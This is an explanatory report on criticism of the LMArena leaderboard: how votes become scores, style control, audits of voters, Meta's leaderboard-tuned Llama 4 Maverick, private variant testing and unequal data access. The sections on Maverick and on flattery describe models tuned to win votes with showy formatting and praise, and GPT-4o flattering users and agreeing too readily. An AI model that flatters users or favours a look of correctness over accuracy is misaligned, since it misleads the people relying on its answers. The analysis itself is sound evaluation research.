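# Edwin Chen's criticism of LMArena and the gaming of AI leaderboards

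## How LMArena ranks models and what Chen says is wrong with it

LMArena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site computes its ranking from a large number of these votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project centred on the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, and in January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena. Every major AI lab uses the ranking, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Labs and other businesses also pay the company to evaluate their models.

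Edwin Chen, one of LMArena's harshest critics, argues that its voters reward answers that look good over answers that are right, and that labs chasing the ranking make their models worse. Chen founded and runs Surge AI, which sells AI labs human-made training data and human evaluations of model answers, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. Chen studied mathematics, computer science and linguistics at MIT and was a research scientist at Google, Facebook and Twitter before starting the company, according to the page for a December 2025 Lenny's Podcast interview, *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*.

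### From a vote to a score

In what LMArena calls a battle, a visitor enters a prompt, such as how to repot a fig tree, and the site shows answers from two models without naming them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' account of the system, explains that visitors may ask anything, keep chatting if the first answers don't settle the matter, and press "tie" or "both are bad" if they are unsure. Once the visitor votes, the site reveals the names and, according to LMArena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, draws new models for the next prompt. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes don't affect the official ranking, which according to LMArena's *FAQ* counts only votes that people cast before they know which model is which.

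LMArena's *How It Works* tells voters to "decide which answer best fits your needs". Voters get no marking scheme and don't have to check facts. The founders thought it was too hard to hold a large and varied crowd to one grading standard, so they asked each person only which of two answers was better.

Each vote then becomes one line in a long table of results: these two models, this winner. To get from the table to a ranking, LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives every competitor a single strength score. The gap between two scores predicts how often one competitor beats the other. On LMArena's scale the prediction is

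$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where $d$ is A's Arena score minus B's. With equal scores, $d$ is zero and each model should win half the time. With a lead of 100 points, $10^{-100/400}$ is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of battles. A 20-point lead predicts only about 53%, which is close to a coin toss. Even a 400-point lead leaves the weaker model winning about one battle in eleven.

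LMArena computes the scores by using the formula in reverse. If A has won 64 of 100 battles against B, their scores should be 100 points apart. With many models, the program looks for the set of scores that makes the actual votes most probable. Two models that have never been paired can still be compared this way, through the opponents they share.

LMArena first ranked models with Elo, the chess rating system, which updates a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. In a December 2023 post, LMArena explained why it switched to fitting all the votes at once. Chess players improve and decline, but most models don't change, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The scores still look like chess ratings because LMArena multiplies the raw coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it describes as "purely cosmetic".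 The added 1,000 doesn't affect the difference between two scores.

Under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, LMArena lists a model on its leaderboard only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. New and leading models appear in more battles than others, so LMArena reweights the votes to keep the extra appearances from skewing the scores. The same statistical method can also account for features of the answers. LMArena uses this for style control, which tries to remove the effect of length and formatting from the scores, and has published the code.

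The basic calculation uses voters' preferences to predict further preferences and does not account for whether an answer is true. Because the formula uses only the differences between scores, no set of votes can lower every model's score together. If all the models on the site began inventing facts at the same rate, the leaderboard could stay unchanged.

### The interview and the post

Chen's case against LMArena comes mainly from his interview with Lenny Rachitsky, which is also on YouTube as *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, and from a post on Surge's blog. The post's history is somewhat complicated.

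Surge AI published the post on December 1, 2025. Its blog index lists the title as "LMArena is a cancer on AI" and the author as "Surge AI Research Team". Chen signs other posts there but not this one, so its claims are Surge's, and only those in the interview are Chen's own. The post's URL has "plague" instead of "cancer", which may be left over from a different title.

The text has also changed. It reached a wide audience in January 2026, when a user called jumploops submitted *LMArena is a cancer on AI* to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Readers there quoted a heading, "The Brutal Choice", that is absent from the version Surge AI had online in June 2026. Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blogs, counted 1,585 words, about twice the length of the June version. Both versions make the same central charges in slightly different words. Surge's index also shows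 a second date for the post, October 22, 2026, but dozens of unrelated posts, some from 2022, have that date or the day before, so it looks more like a change to the whole site than another rewrite.

### The argument, step by step

Taken together, the interview and the post make an argument in five steps, and the support for them is very uneven.

1. Voters skim and do not check facts. Chen told Rachitsky that they look at the answers for two seconds and pick "whatever looks flashiest". Neither Chen nor Surge offers a measurement of how long people take, so the two seconds are probably best read as a figure of speech. It would be an extreme figure if true. In the founders' early data the average answer ran to 269 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 200 words, and reading two of those properly takes more than a minute. Surge adds a structural reason: the voters are unpaid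 volunteers, and nobody removes the ones who keep missing hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. Surge's further claim that there is "no quality control" goes too far. Chiang and colleagues describe a test that compares a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. But that test looks for people who vote unlike the crowd, and it would pass anyone who shares the crowd's weaknesses.

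2. Length, bold text and emojis therefore win, even when the answer is false. According to Chen, the easiest way up the table is to add bold type, double the emojis and triple the length, even if the model starts getting things wrong. This is the step with data behind it. Chen says Surge has seen the pattern in its own data, and Surge reports that it checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge does not say how many points each trick is worth.

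3. Rank brings sales and promotions. Chen describes business customers who ask a lab's sales staff why they should buy a model that is only fifth on LMArena. Researchers at the labs, Chen says, tell Surge that climbing the leaderboard is their only route to promotion, though they expect the climb to make their model worse. All of this is hearsay from people Chen doesn't name. It isn't worthless hearsay: Surge works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to the notes to a second interview, Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), so Chen is in a position to hear such things. An outsider has no way to check how common they are.

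4. Labs therefore optimise for rank, and accuracy suffers. This is mostly an inference from the earlier steps. Surge supports it with one case, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for the leaderboard. On Unsupervised Learning Chen called the pursuit of LMArena "basically optimizing for clickbait" and told of a leading lab whose models got worse for six to twelve months without anyone knowing. If that happened, it shows a lab with poor measurements, which is a different thing from a lab that LMArena led astray. The evidence this step needs is a before-and-after test, in which someone tunes a model to win votes and then measures its accuracy again. Surge's post contains no such test.

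5. Statistical corrections cannot rescue careless votes. Surge notes that LMArena's leaders acknowledge their voters' taste for emojis and length, and that they adjust the scores for it. Surge's answer is that they are "attempting alchemy" and that "you can't patch a broken foundation". These are analogies, with no statistical argument attached.

Some users of the site disputed the first step of the argument, that voters skim. On Hacker News, the commenter aucisson_masque wrote that they ask about niche subjects they know perfectly well, where mistakes are easy to spot, and assumed that other people do the same. Another commenter replied that there was no reason to think such a person was typical. Chen and Surge do little more to settle the question, so both sides are relying mostly on their impressions of the voters.

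### The parallel with social media

Chen's years at social media companies explain much of the argument's tone. In the interview, Chen recalled that whenever those companies optimised their feeds for engagement (clicks and time spent), "terrible things happened", and the feeds filled with clickbait, bikinis, Bigfoot and pictures of skin diseases. This could happen without anyone at the companies wanting it, because a ranking system that promotes whatever people click on will promote things they can't help clicking on, often things they would not choose on reflection.

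Chen expects AI to go the same way. Chen argues that the easiest way to hook users is to tell them how brilliant they are, and cites ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy. A model trained to please in the moment will also go along with a user's delusions and conspiracy theories. The worry predates LMArena, as Plushcap's list of Surge posts includes one from February 2022, under Chen's name, on moving Facebook's algorithms beyond engagement.

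In the interview, Chen raises engagement as a further worry alongside leaderboards, while Surge's post combines the two and treats LMArena votes as an "engagement metric", which is not quite accurate. A social feed records what people do unprompted, and the company profits when they stay longer. LMArena asks visitors an explicit question and counts their answers, however long they stay. Both use a quick reaction in place of a considered judgement, and somebody with a lot at stake then optimises for that reaction. This similarity makes Chen's fear reasonable, but it doesn't show that the harm has happened or how large it is.

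### Careless votes and slanted votes

Surge's claim that corrections are hopeless doesn't distinguish between two kinds of bad vote that affect a Bradley-Terry score very differently. A Hacker News commenter called coderenegade defended LMArena by arguing that it shouldn't matter whether voters are experts as long as they are right more than half the time, because with enough votes the errors cancel out.

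That holds if the careless voters click at random. Suppose careful readers prefer model A to model B in 64% of battles, a lead of 100 points, and 30% of voters choose at random without reading. Model A then wins about 60% of battles (70% of the voters at 64%, and the rest at 50%). Its lead shrinks to about 69 points, but it stays ahead. Random votes narrow the gaps between models without changing their order, and collecting more votes makes up for the lost precision.

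Now suppose the same 30% all pick the answer that is longer and has more bold type, and that model B always writes that answer. Model A then wins only about 45% of battles, and its 100-point lead becomes a deficit of about 36 points. Collecting more votes doesn't correct the order and only narrows the margin of error around the wrong scores.

So Chen's case depends more on whether hasty voters share a bias than on how long voters spend reading. If they do share one, how much a correction can help depends on the bias. Style control can adjust for a preference for length or bold type, because a program can count words and formatting marks. A preference for confident but false answers is harder to correct, because someone would first have to identify the false answers, and LMArena does not ask its voters to do that.

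## Whether voters reward style over correctness

### Surge's check of 500 votes

Surge AI's main evidence against the voters is its own check of 500 votes, in which it disagreed with 52%. In the earlier version of the post, it also said it strongly disagreed with 39%. Surge doesn't disclose who rated the votes, whether the raters saw the original vote first, how it selected the 500 or how it counted ties, and any of these could change the result substantially.

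In one of the two votes Surge describes, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches (π × 4.5²) and the rectangular one covers 117, so at the same depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much batter. The losing answer got this right. In the other vote, the winning answer put a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. But Surge picked these examples, and two votes are too few to show how often voters prefer answers with factual errors.

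A careful rater who always prefers one of two answers would disagree with a coin flip half the time. Surge disagreed with 52% of 500 votes, and the margin of error is about four points either way, so its result is what one would expect if the voters had chosen at random. That is a harsher judgment of the voters than Edwin Chen's own claim that they reward style over correctness, since voters who always picked the longer answer would still be right whenever it was better.

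Ties might explain part of the disagreement. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Zihan Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that about 17% of the votes it studied were "both are bad". If Surge's raters always named a winner, every such vote would count as a disagreement. At that rate, these votes would account for 17 of the 52 percentage points of disagreement, and the raters would have disagreed with about 42% of the remaining votes. Plain ties would lower that figure further.

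Differences in taste might explain some more of the disagreement. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had passed attention checks judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and any two of them agreed only 56% of the time. If many of Surge's 500 battles were about poems or pep talks, 48% agreement would be low but not alarming.

The 39% rate of strong disagreement fits poorly with both explanations, because people rarely disagree strongly about a toss-up. It also fits oddly with voting at random. Random voters would get half of the clear-cut battles wrong, so about 78% of the sampled battles would need to have had a clearly better answer. Voters should find a sample like that fairly easy.

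### What fact-checkers made of the crowd's votes

Chiang and colleagues ran a better documented check in early 2024. They drew 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, faced one of two weaker models, and had Berkeley graduate students judge the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the student and the pair of models, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

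Chiang and colleagues attributed most of that shortfall of five to ten points in agreement to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. LMArena's founders had therefore conceded the substance of Surge's complaint well before Surge made it.

The win rates from the same test look much like the effect of random error. Against Llama-2-13B, the weaker of the two opponents, the students preferred GPT-4 Turbo in about 88% of battles and the voters in 81%. If 18% of voters had clicked at random and the rest had judged like the students, GPT-4 Turbo would have won almost exactly 81%. For the other opponent, GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 27% of voters would have had to click at random to explain the gap. The better model still won easily in both cases. But the win rates alone can't rule out a slant towards the weaker models' style, which could have produced the same gaps.

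This evidence is also old, and it comes from LMArena's founders, who were evaluating their own platform. They used pairs in which one model was much stronger than the other, at a time when weak models made obvious mistakes. Strong models make subtler errors, and voters comparing two of them probably miss more.

The study by Zihan Chen and colleagues is newer and far larger, though its votes date from May 2023 to August 2024. It covers 1.26 million votes on models that did not change during that period. The researchers estimated from these votes that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average model from May 2023, compared with 50% if people had voted at random.

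They also found that voters became harder to please. Across fourteen pairs of unchanged models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. The same voters also became harsher on the same pairs. Voters seem to have held answers to a higher standard, though it could be a standard of appearance rather than correctness. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

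So Surge's 52% can't mean that LMArena's votes in general carry no information, at least not in those years. The sample may have been unusual, or Surge's raters may have wanted different things from an answer than the voters did. LMArena released 140,000 conversations alongside *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, so anyone could settle this by repeating the audit on a documented random sample. But votes can carry plenty of information and still be biased towards style, which is the more serious part of Edwin Chen's charge.

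### How style control works

LMArena has itself measured how much style sways voters. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, introduced its method, style control, in August 2024. For each battle, a program counts the tokens, headers, pieces of bold text and lists in both answers. For each feature, it then divides the difference between the two counts by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens gives about 0.02 when the answers are 500 and 520 tokens long (20/1,020), but about 0.33 when they are 20 and 40 tokens long (20/60). This reflects how different the answers look better than the raw gap does.

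These differences go into the same regression that produces the Arena scores:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, each $z$ is the difference in one style feature, and each $\gamma$ is the weight voters seem to give that feature. The program estimates them all together. It can separate a model's strength from its style because the same model writes relatively long answers in some battles and shorter ones in others. If it wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the weight on length goes up and those wins add less to its estimated strength. LMArena then ranks the models by the $\beta$ values alone.

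Length had a much larger effect than the other features. *SciArena* (2025) cites a weight of 0.25 for length on LMArena. Between two equally strong models, a length advantage of one standard deviation (a fairly typical gap) would therefore raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. That equals about 43 Arena points, enough to reorder models whose scores are close. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

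LMArena later extended the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Connor Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025), which added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer. Another AI model graded the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), LMArena applied the same technique in May 2026 to battles that it starts inside ordinary chats, where voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. As of July 2026, LMArena published both a raw and a style-controlled ranking.

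Surge gives all this too little credit when it describes a broken foundation, but false confidence is still hard to correct for. An AI model could grade how confident each answer sounds, just as one already grades tone, and LMArena could add that grade to the regression. But this would penalize confident answers whether they were right or wrong. In the cake-pan battle, a confident tone would have been justified in the answer that deserved to win.

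### Bias or quality

A longer answer may also be a better one. Li and colleagues gave the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the problem is both longer and more likely to be right. The regression accounts for length but not correctness, so style control may lower a model's score for answers that won because they were better. Li and colleagues called their analysis observational and said they hoped to run randomised trials.

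The most thorough attempt to separate style from correctness is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. In a regression that included all their measurements, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 8% for length and 3% for emojis. Between equal models, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of battles instead of 50%. The effects are real but much smaller than Edwin Chen's account of how to climb the leaderboard would suggest. The figures aren't directly comparable with LMArena's, because the two analyses scale the features differently.

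The association with varied vocabulary, which a voter notices only by reading, was larger, at 17%. It may partly reflect more specific answers, since technical terms also add variety. Either way, it would be unlikely if voters looked only at the layout. On the other hand, when Zilinskas and colleagues looked at formatting alone, the association with bold text was 30% in conversations with one question and 7% in longer ones. People who spend more time with the answers may care less about how they look, although those who chose to continue may have been different from the start. Compar:IA's organisers concede in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may not read both answers carefully.

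Switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th on the live French leaderboard in July 2026. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings with tests that don't depend on votes and found no clear sign that adjusting for formatting improved the match, though many people would find the adjusted French order more believable. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability, and the ranking adjusted for formatting had 0.70. The raw ranking was also slightly ahead on the six other tests, but none of the differences was statistically clear. The index had no matching scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium.

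There is no sign here that removing the influence of formatting brings the ranking closer to measured ability, as it should if formatting were only a distraction. The results also don't show that voters are right to reward formatting. Testing that would require showing voters the same content in different layouts, an experiment that Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for two years after LMArena had raised the idea.

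### Citations that don't support the claim

LMArena's ranking of models that search the web offers stronger evidence that voters reward the look of correctness. These models cite sources, so researchers can check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. *Search Arena* (2025) found that voters preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations (weight 0.27) helped almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, though voters who checked the sources would presumably have penalized answers that included them.

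This finding is closer to Edwin Chen's criticism than the findings on bold text are, because citations are supposed to indicate accuracy, and voters rewarded them whether or not they indicated anything. The study covers one type of answer, and it doesn't show that voters are equally likely to miss a wrong date or sum.

Voters on SciArena, a similar site for questions about scientific literature, behave differently from LMArena's and presumably know more about their subjects. *SciArena* reports that these voters rewarded citations that supported the claim and penalised irrelevant ones. The weight for length on SciArena was 0.14, a little over half of LMArena's. A later analysis of SciArena votes, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), found no significant preference for longer answers and a slight preference for fewer citations.

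*SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skills in role-play, required annotators to justify every choice, and the longer answer won only 51% of the time. Length had little chance to matter because the answers were short and usually similar in length. Still, whether voters prefer answers that are long or look scholarly seems to depend on who the voters are and what the site requires of them, which is very little on LMArena.

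LMArena came closest to answering this criticism on July 14, 2026, when it began to rank models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by preference, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Two weeks later it launched AutoEvals, which rank models with programs based on millions of past votes. Those programs will probably reproduce any bias the voters have.

### Llama 4 Maverick

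Surge AI's one example of a lab that tuned a model for the ranking is Meta. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its second place on LMArena, but the model that ranked second was an "experimental chat version", not the one Meta had released. According to Surge AI, the experimental version responded to "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, and never gave a simple answer. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

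LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that the version was customised for human preference. It also promised to update its rules. Meta had tested 27 private variants (unreleased versions under code names) before the launch, which is the subject of a separate dispute.

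In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to rank near the top of the leaderboard, and that optimising too much for such benchmarks had "led us astray". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

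With style control on, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth place, according to The Decoder. If the two versions differed only in their tuning for voters, that tuning gained thirty places, of which style control removed only three. Ranks are a crude measure because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores, and the versions may have differed in other ways. Still, voters seem to have liked something that style control, which adjusts for tokens, headers, bold text and lists, mostly didn't account for.

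Edwin Chen's argument requires that the experimental version made more mistakes than the released one, but the rankings don't show whether it did. Zuckerberg used "astray" to mean that the tuning hadn't led to the best product, the most usage or the best feedback inside Meta's own assistant. His admission supports Chen only partly, because usage and feedback also measure what people like.

### Flattery

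Emojis and a cheerful tone may be part of what the four counts missed. In LMArena's analysis of tone, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They lost even to very negative answers, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, complained that it was hard to find an answer by the experimental Maverick that didn't open by praising the user's question.

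Edwin Chen's example of flattery is ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI traced the problem partly to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which are separate from LMArena votes. The episode supports the general worry about training on quick approval, but it is not evidence that LMArena made a model worse.

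People seem to like flattery in other settings. Stanford researchers reported in *Science* in 2026 that users preferred the models that distorted their moral judgement most, according to Grande AI Hub Digest's *Stanford Researchers Quantify How AI Flattery Warps Moral Judgment* (2026). LMArena's visitors are probably not immune. The adjustment for tone can catch gushing praise, but it would miss an answer that uses a neutral tone to agree with a visitor's mistaken belief.

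## Private testing and unequal data: The Leaderboard Illusion and LMArena's reply

If LMArena's voters read every answer carefully and checked the facts, most of Edwin Chen's criticism would no longer apply, but a second criticism still would. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which came out in April 2025 and later appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, Singh, Nan and colleagues argue that the organisers' rules favour a few large companies. Those companies could test many unreleased models in private and publish only the best result, and they received far more of the site's data than anyone else.

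The study draws on about 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 companies and labs. Most of the records came from LMArena, but its released data leaves out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and voted only for ties to avoid affecting the ranking. The study does not cover deliberate vote manipulation by outsiders, which other researchers have shown to be possible.

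Several of the authors work at Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. Its latest model, Command A, ranked 19th at the time, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst had already said that the ranking doesn't show which models suit businesses, the company's market. Another author works at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the site. The paper discloses Cohere's submissions. In a passage quoted in Willison (2025), *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the authors explain that they first contacted LMArena because a Cohere model seemed to appear in too few battles, and then learned that some companies were testing several variants privately. Cohere's stake is a good reason to check the numbers. Competing on the leaderboard also gave the researchers information an outsider wouldn't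 have, including more than 500,000 prompts that LMArena had sent to Cohere's models.

### Many tries, one published score

When a company tests a private variant, LMArena shows it in battles under a code name, reports the score to the company once there are enough votes, and then removes the variant. A company can test many variants this way, release the one that scored highest and never mention the rest. This selective disclosure pushes scores up because every Arena score depends partly on luck. If a company entered one model under twenty code names, the twenty scores would differ a little, and the highest would almost certainly exceed the model's true strength.

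Singh and colleagues traced 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. Reka, a small startup, had one, and the researchers found none from a university. They identified each variant's maker from the model's own answers, which can be wrong, and couldn't identify the maker of 14 more variants. The three months also included the run-up to Meta's Llama 4, so Meta's total is probably higher than usual.

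The practice may be older. In November 2024, Google took first place on the 14th, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it with another model on the 21st. Companies rarely finish two new models in a week, so Google probably had several in testing, though this evidence is circumstantial.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied that large labs got special treatment. It said that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It also said LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The comparison is fair for those two companies, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* found only three private variants from OpenAI and one from xAI, but it leaves out Meta and Google. Cohere also submitted several of its nine models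 for the study itself, and had never tested a private variant on the site before then.

LMArena also rejected the charge that its policy was unstated, pointing out that it had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models. But in the same reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants, so the published rules apparently had not said this. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* included the permission by mid-2025.

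LMArena first answered the charge of selective disclosure on X, saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This reply disappointed Willison because it left out the main point, which is that the company sees all its scores before it decides which model to release.

### Two tests on the live site

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues tried multiple submissions themselves, using Cohere's Aya Vision models, which can answer questions about images. They first entered two identical copies of the smaller model without telling LMArena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

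Each identical copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the gap between the two scores has a margin of about 30 points (√(21² + 21²)), and two identical models would score at least 17 points apart, as these did, about a quarter of the time. LMArena objected on essentially these grounds, and the test indeed reveals no fault in its measurements. But it does show that a company can gain four places by luck with only two tries.

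Chance explains the second gap less well. The gap was 38 points, with a margin of error of about 34, based on margins of roughly 27 and 20 for the two versions. Equally strong models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time. The two versions' ranges overlap slightly, but that can happen even when a difference is larger than chance would normally produce. One pair of models is still limited evidence, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points.

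### Luck fades and taste does not

How much a company gains by testing many variants depends on how lucky the best one was and on how much the variants really differ. If both follow a bell curve, then

$$\text{expected best score} = \mu + m_N\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the variants' average true score, $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the spread of their true scores and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the spread that luck adds. The multiplier $m_N$ grows slowly with the number of variants. It is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50.

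Identical variants differ in score only by luck. After 3,000 votes $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues get nearly 18 because their approximation for $m_N$ overestimates it. LMArena puts the effect at about 11. The two sides hardly disagree about the size of this effect, and even 18 extra points would barely change how often a model wins.

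LMArena pointed out that this kind of error also shrinks as new votes come in. If the chosen model collects another 3,000 votes after its release, the earlier luck doesn't affect those votes, and the error in the combined score falls by half.

When the variants really differ, most of the gain from picking the top scorer is permanent. If their true scores have a spread of 20 points, an example from the paper, the best of 50 variants should score about 47 points above the average one. About 43 of those points reflect a real preference among LMArena's voters, and fresh votes will remove only the other four.

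LMArena considers this a benefit. It argued that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. In a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people, that is "a positive thing". LMArena is right about the statistics. The researchers call the whole gain "bias", but that word doesn't suit a score that correctly predicts future votes.

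The unfairness remains, though, because a company that enters one variant can expect an average variant's score, while a rival that enters fifty gets the score of its best. In one of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one this way. Private testing also selects the variant that LMArena's voters like most, so if two variants are equally accurate, it picks the one whose style voters favour. Any slant among the voters, which is Chen's concern, would therefore do more damage when companies can test many variants.

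Nobody outside LMArena and the companies knows how large the real differences between variants are. LMArena objected to a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants in their simulation arbitrarily. The revised paper is inconsistent about the gain, giving about 100 points from ten variants in a summary but about 50 points from twenty in the description of the simulation. The NeurIPS abstract and slides contain neither figure.

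The lower figure is easier to believe. Gaining 100 points by testing ten variants would require their scores to have a spread of about 65 points, which is a lot for versions of one model. Gaining 50 points from twenty variants would require a spread of about 27, which is compatible with the 38-point gap between Cohere's two versions. LMArena has the scores of Meta's 27 variants and could settle much of the question by publishing them.

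### Who gets the data

Every battle sends the visitor's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model can keep all the prompts it receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Developers whose models run on somebody else's servers often had to ask LMArena for the data, and could get only 20% of their own models' conversations.

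One reason for the difference is how often LMArena picks each model. In the researchers' sample, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of battles on their busiest days, while Reka's peak was 3.3%. These figures are rough because the researchers collected only about 150 battles a day. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Private variants also bring in more data. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three.

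The two sides also gave very different figures for open models, mostly because they counted different things. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and said the true one was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only open-source models, while LMArena's also includes open-weight models. According to the NeurIPS slides, proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, which leaves 38.6% for both kinds of open model, close to LMArena's figure.

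Appearing in more battles doesn't by itself raise a model's score, since LMArena reweights the votes. The advantage would come from how a company uses the prompts.

### Training on LMArena's data

Old prompts are useful because many visitors ask questions that have been asked before. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

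To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in their training examples. None of the first copy's examples came from LMArena, compared with 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The researchers compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from LMArena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

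| Training examples from LMArena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a gain of 112%, is the relative rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an AI model had judged these answers rather than human voters, so the test didn't show a gain on LMArena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's ranking has a 98.6% correlation with LMArena's. That is some reassurance, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on LMArena's own prompts. The first version of the abstract described the gain as "on the arena distribution", while the NeurIPS version names ArenaHard.

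The researchers interpret the flat exam scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model adapted to one test without improving in general. That may be right, but a multiple-choice exam mostly tests knowledge that a model picked up earlier in training, so a model could get better at answering open questions of every kind without improving on MMLU. Open questions from a source other than LMArena would have been a better check.

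This experiment is also close to the before-and-after test missing from Surge AI's post, and it gives little support to Chen's criticism. The model became far better at LMArena's kind of question and lost 0.6 points on the exam, or 2.1 points in the middle version. But the researchers trained on a sample of LMArena's conversations and did not push the model to win votes regardless of other effects. A lab that did might lose more accuracy.

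### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models took part in hardly any battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025. LMArena's published code listed only 47 models as retired. Some of the 205 were probably on that list, but most can't have been. The share of models that were inactive or retired was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source models, a fairly modest difference.

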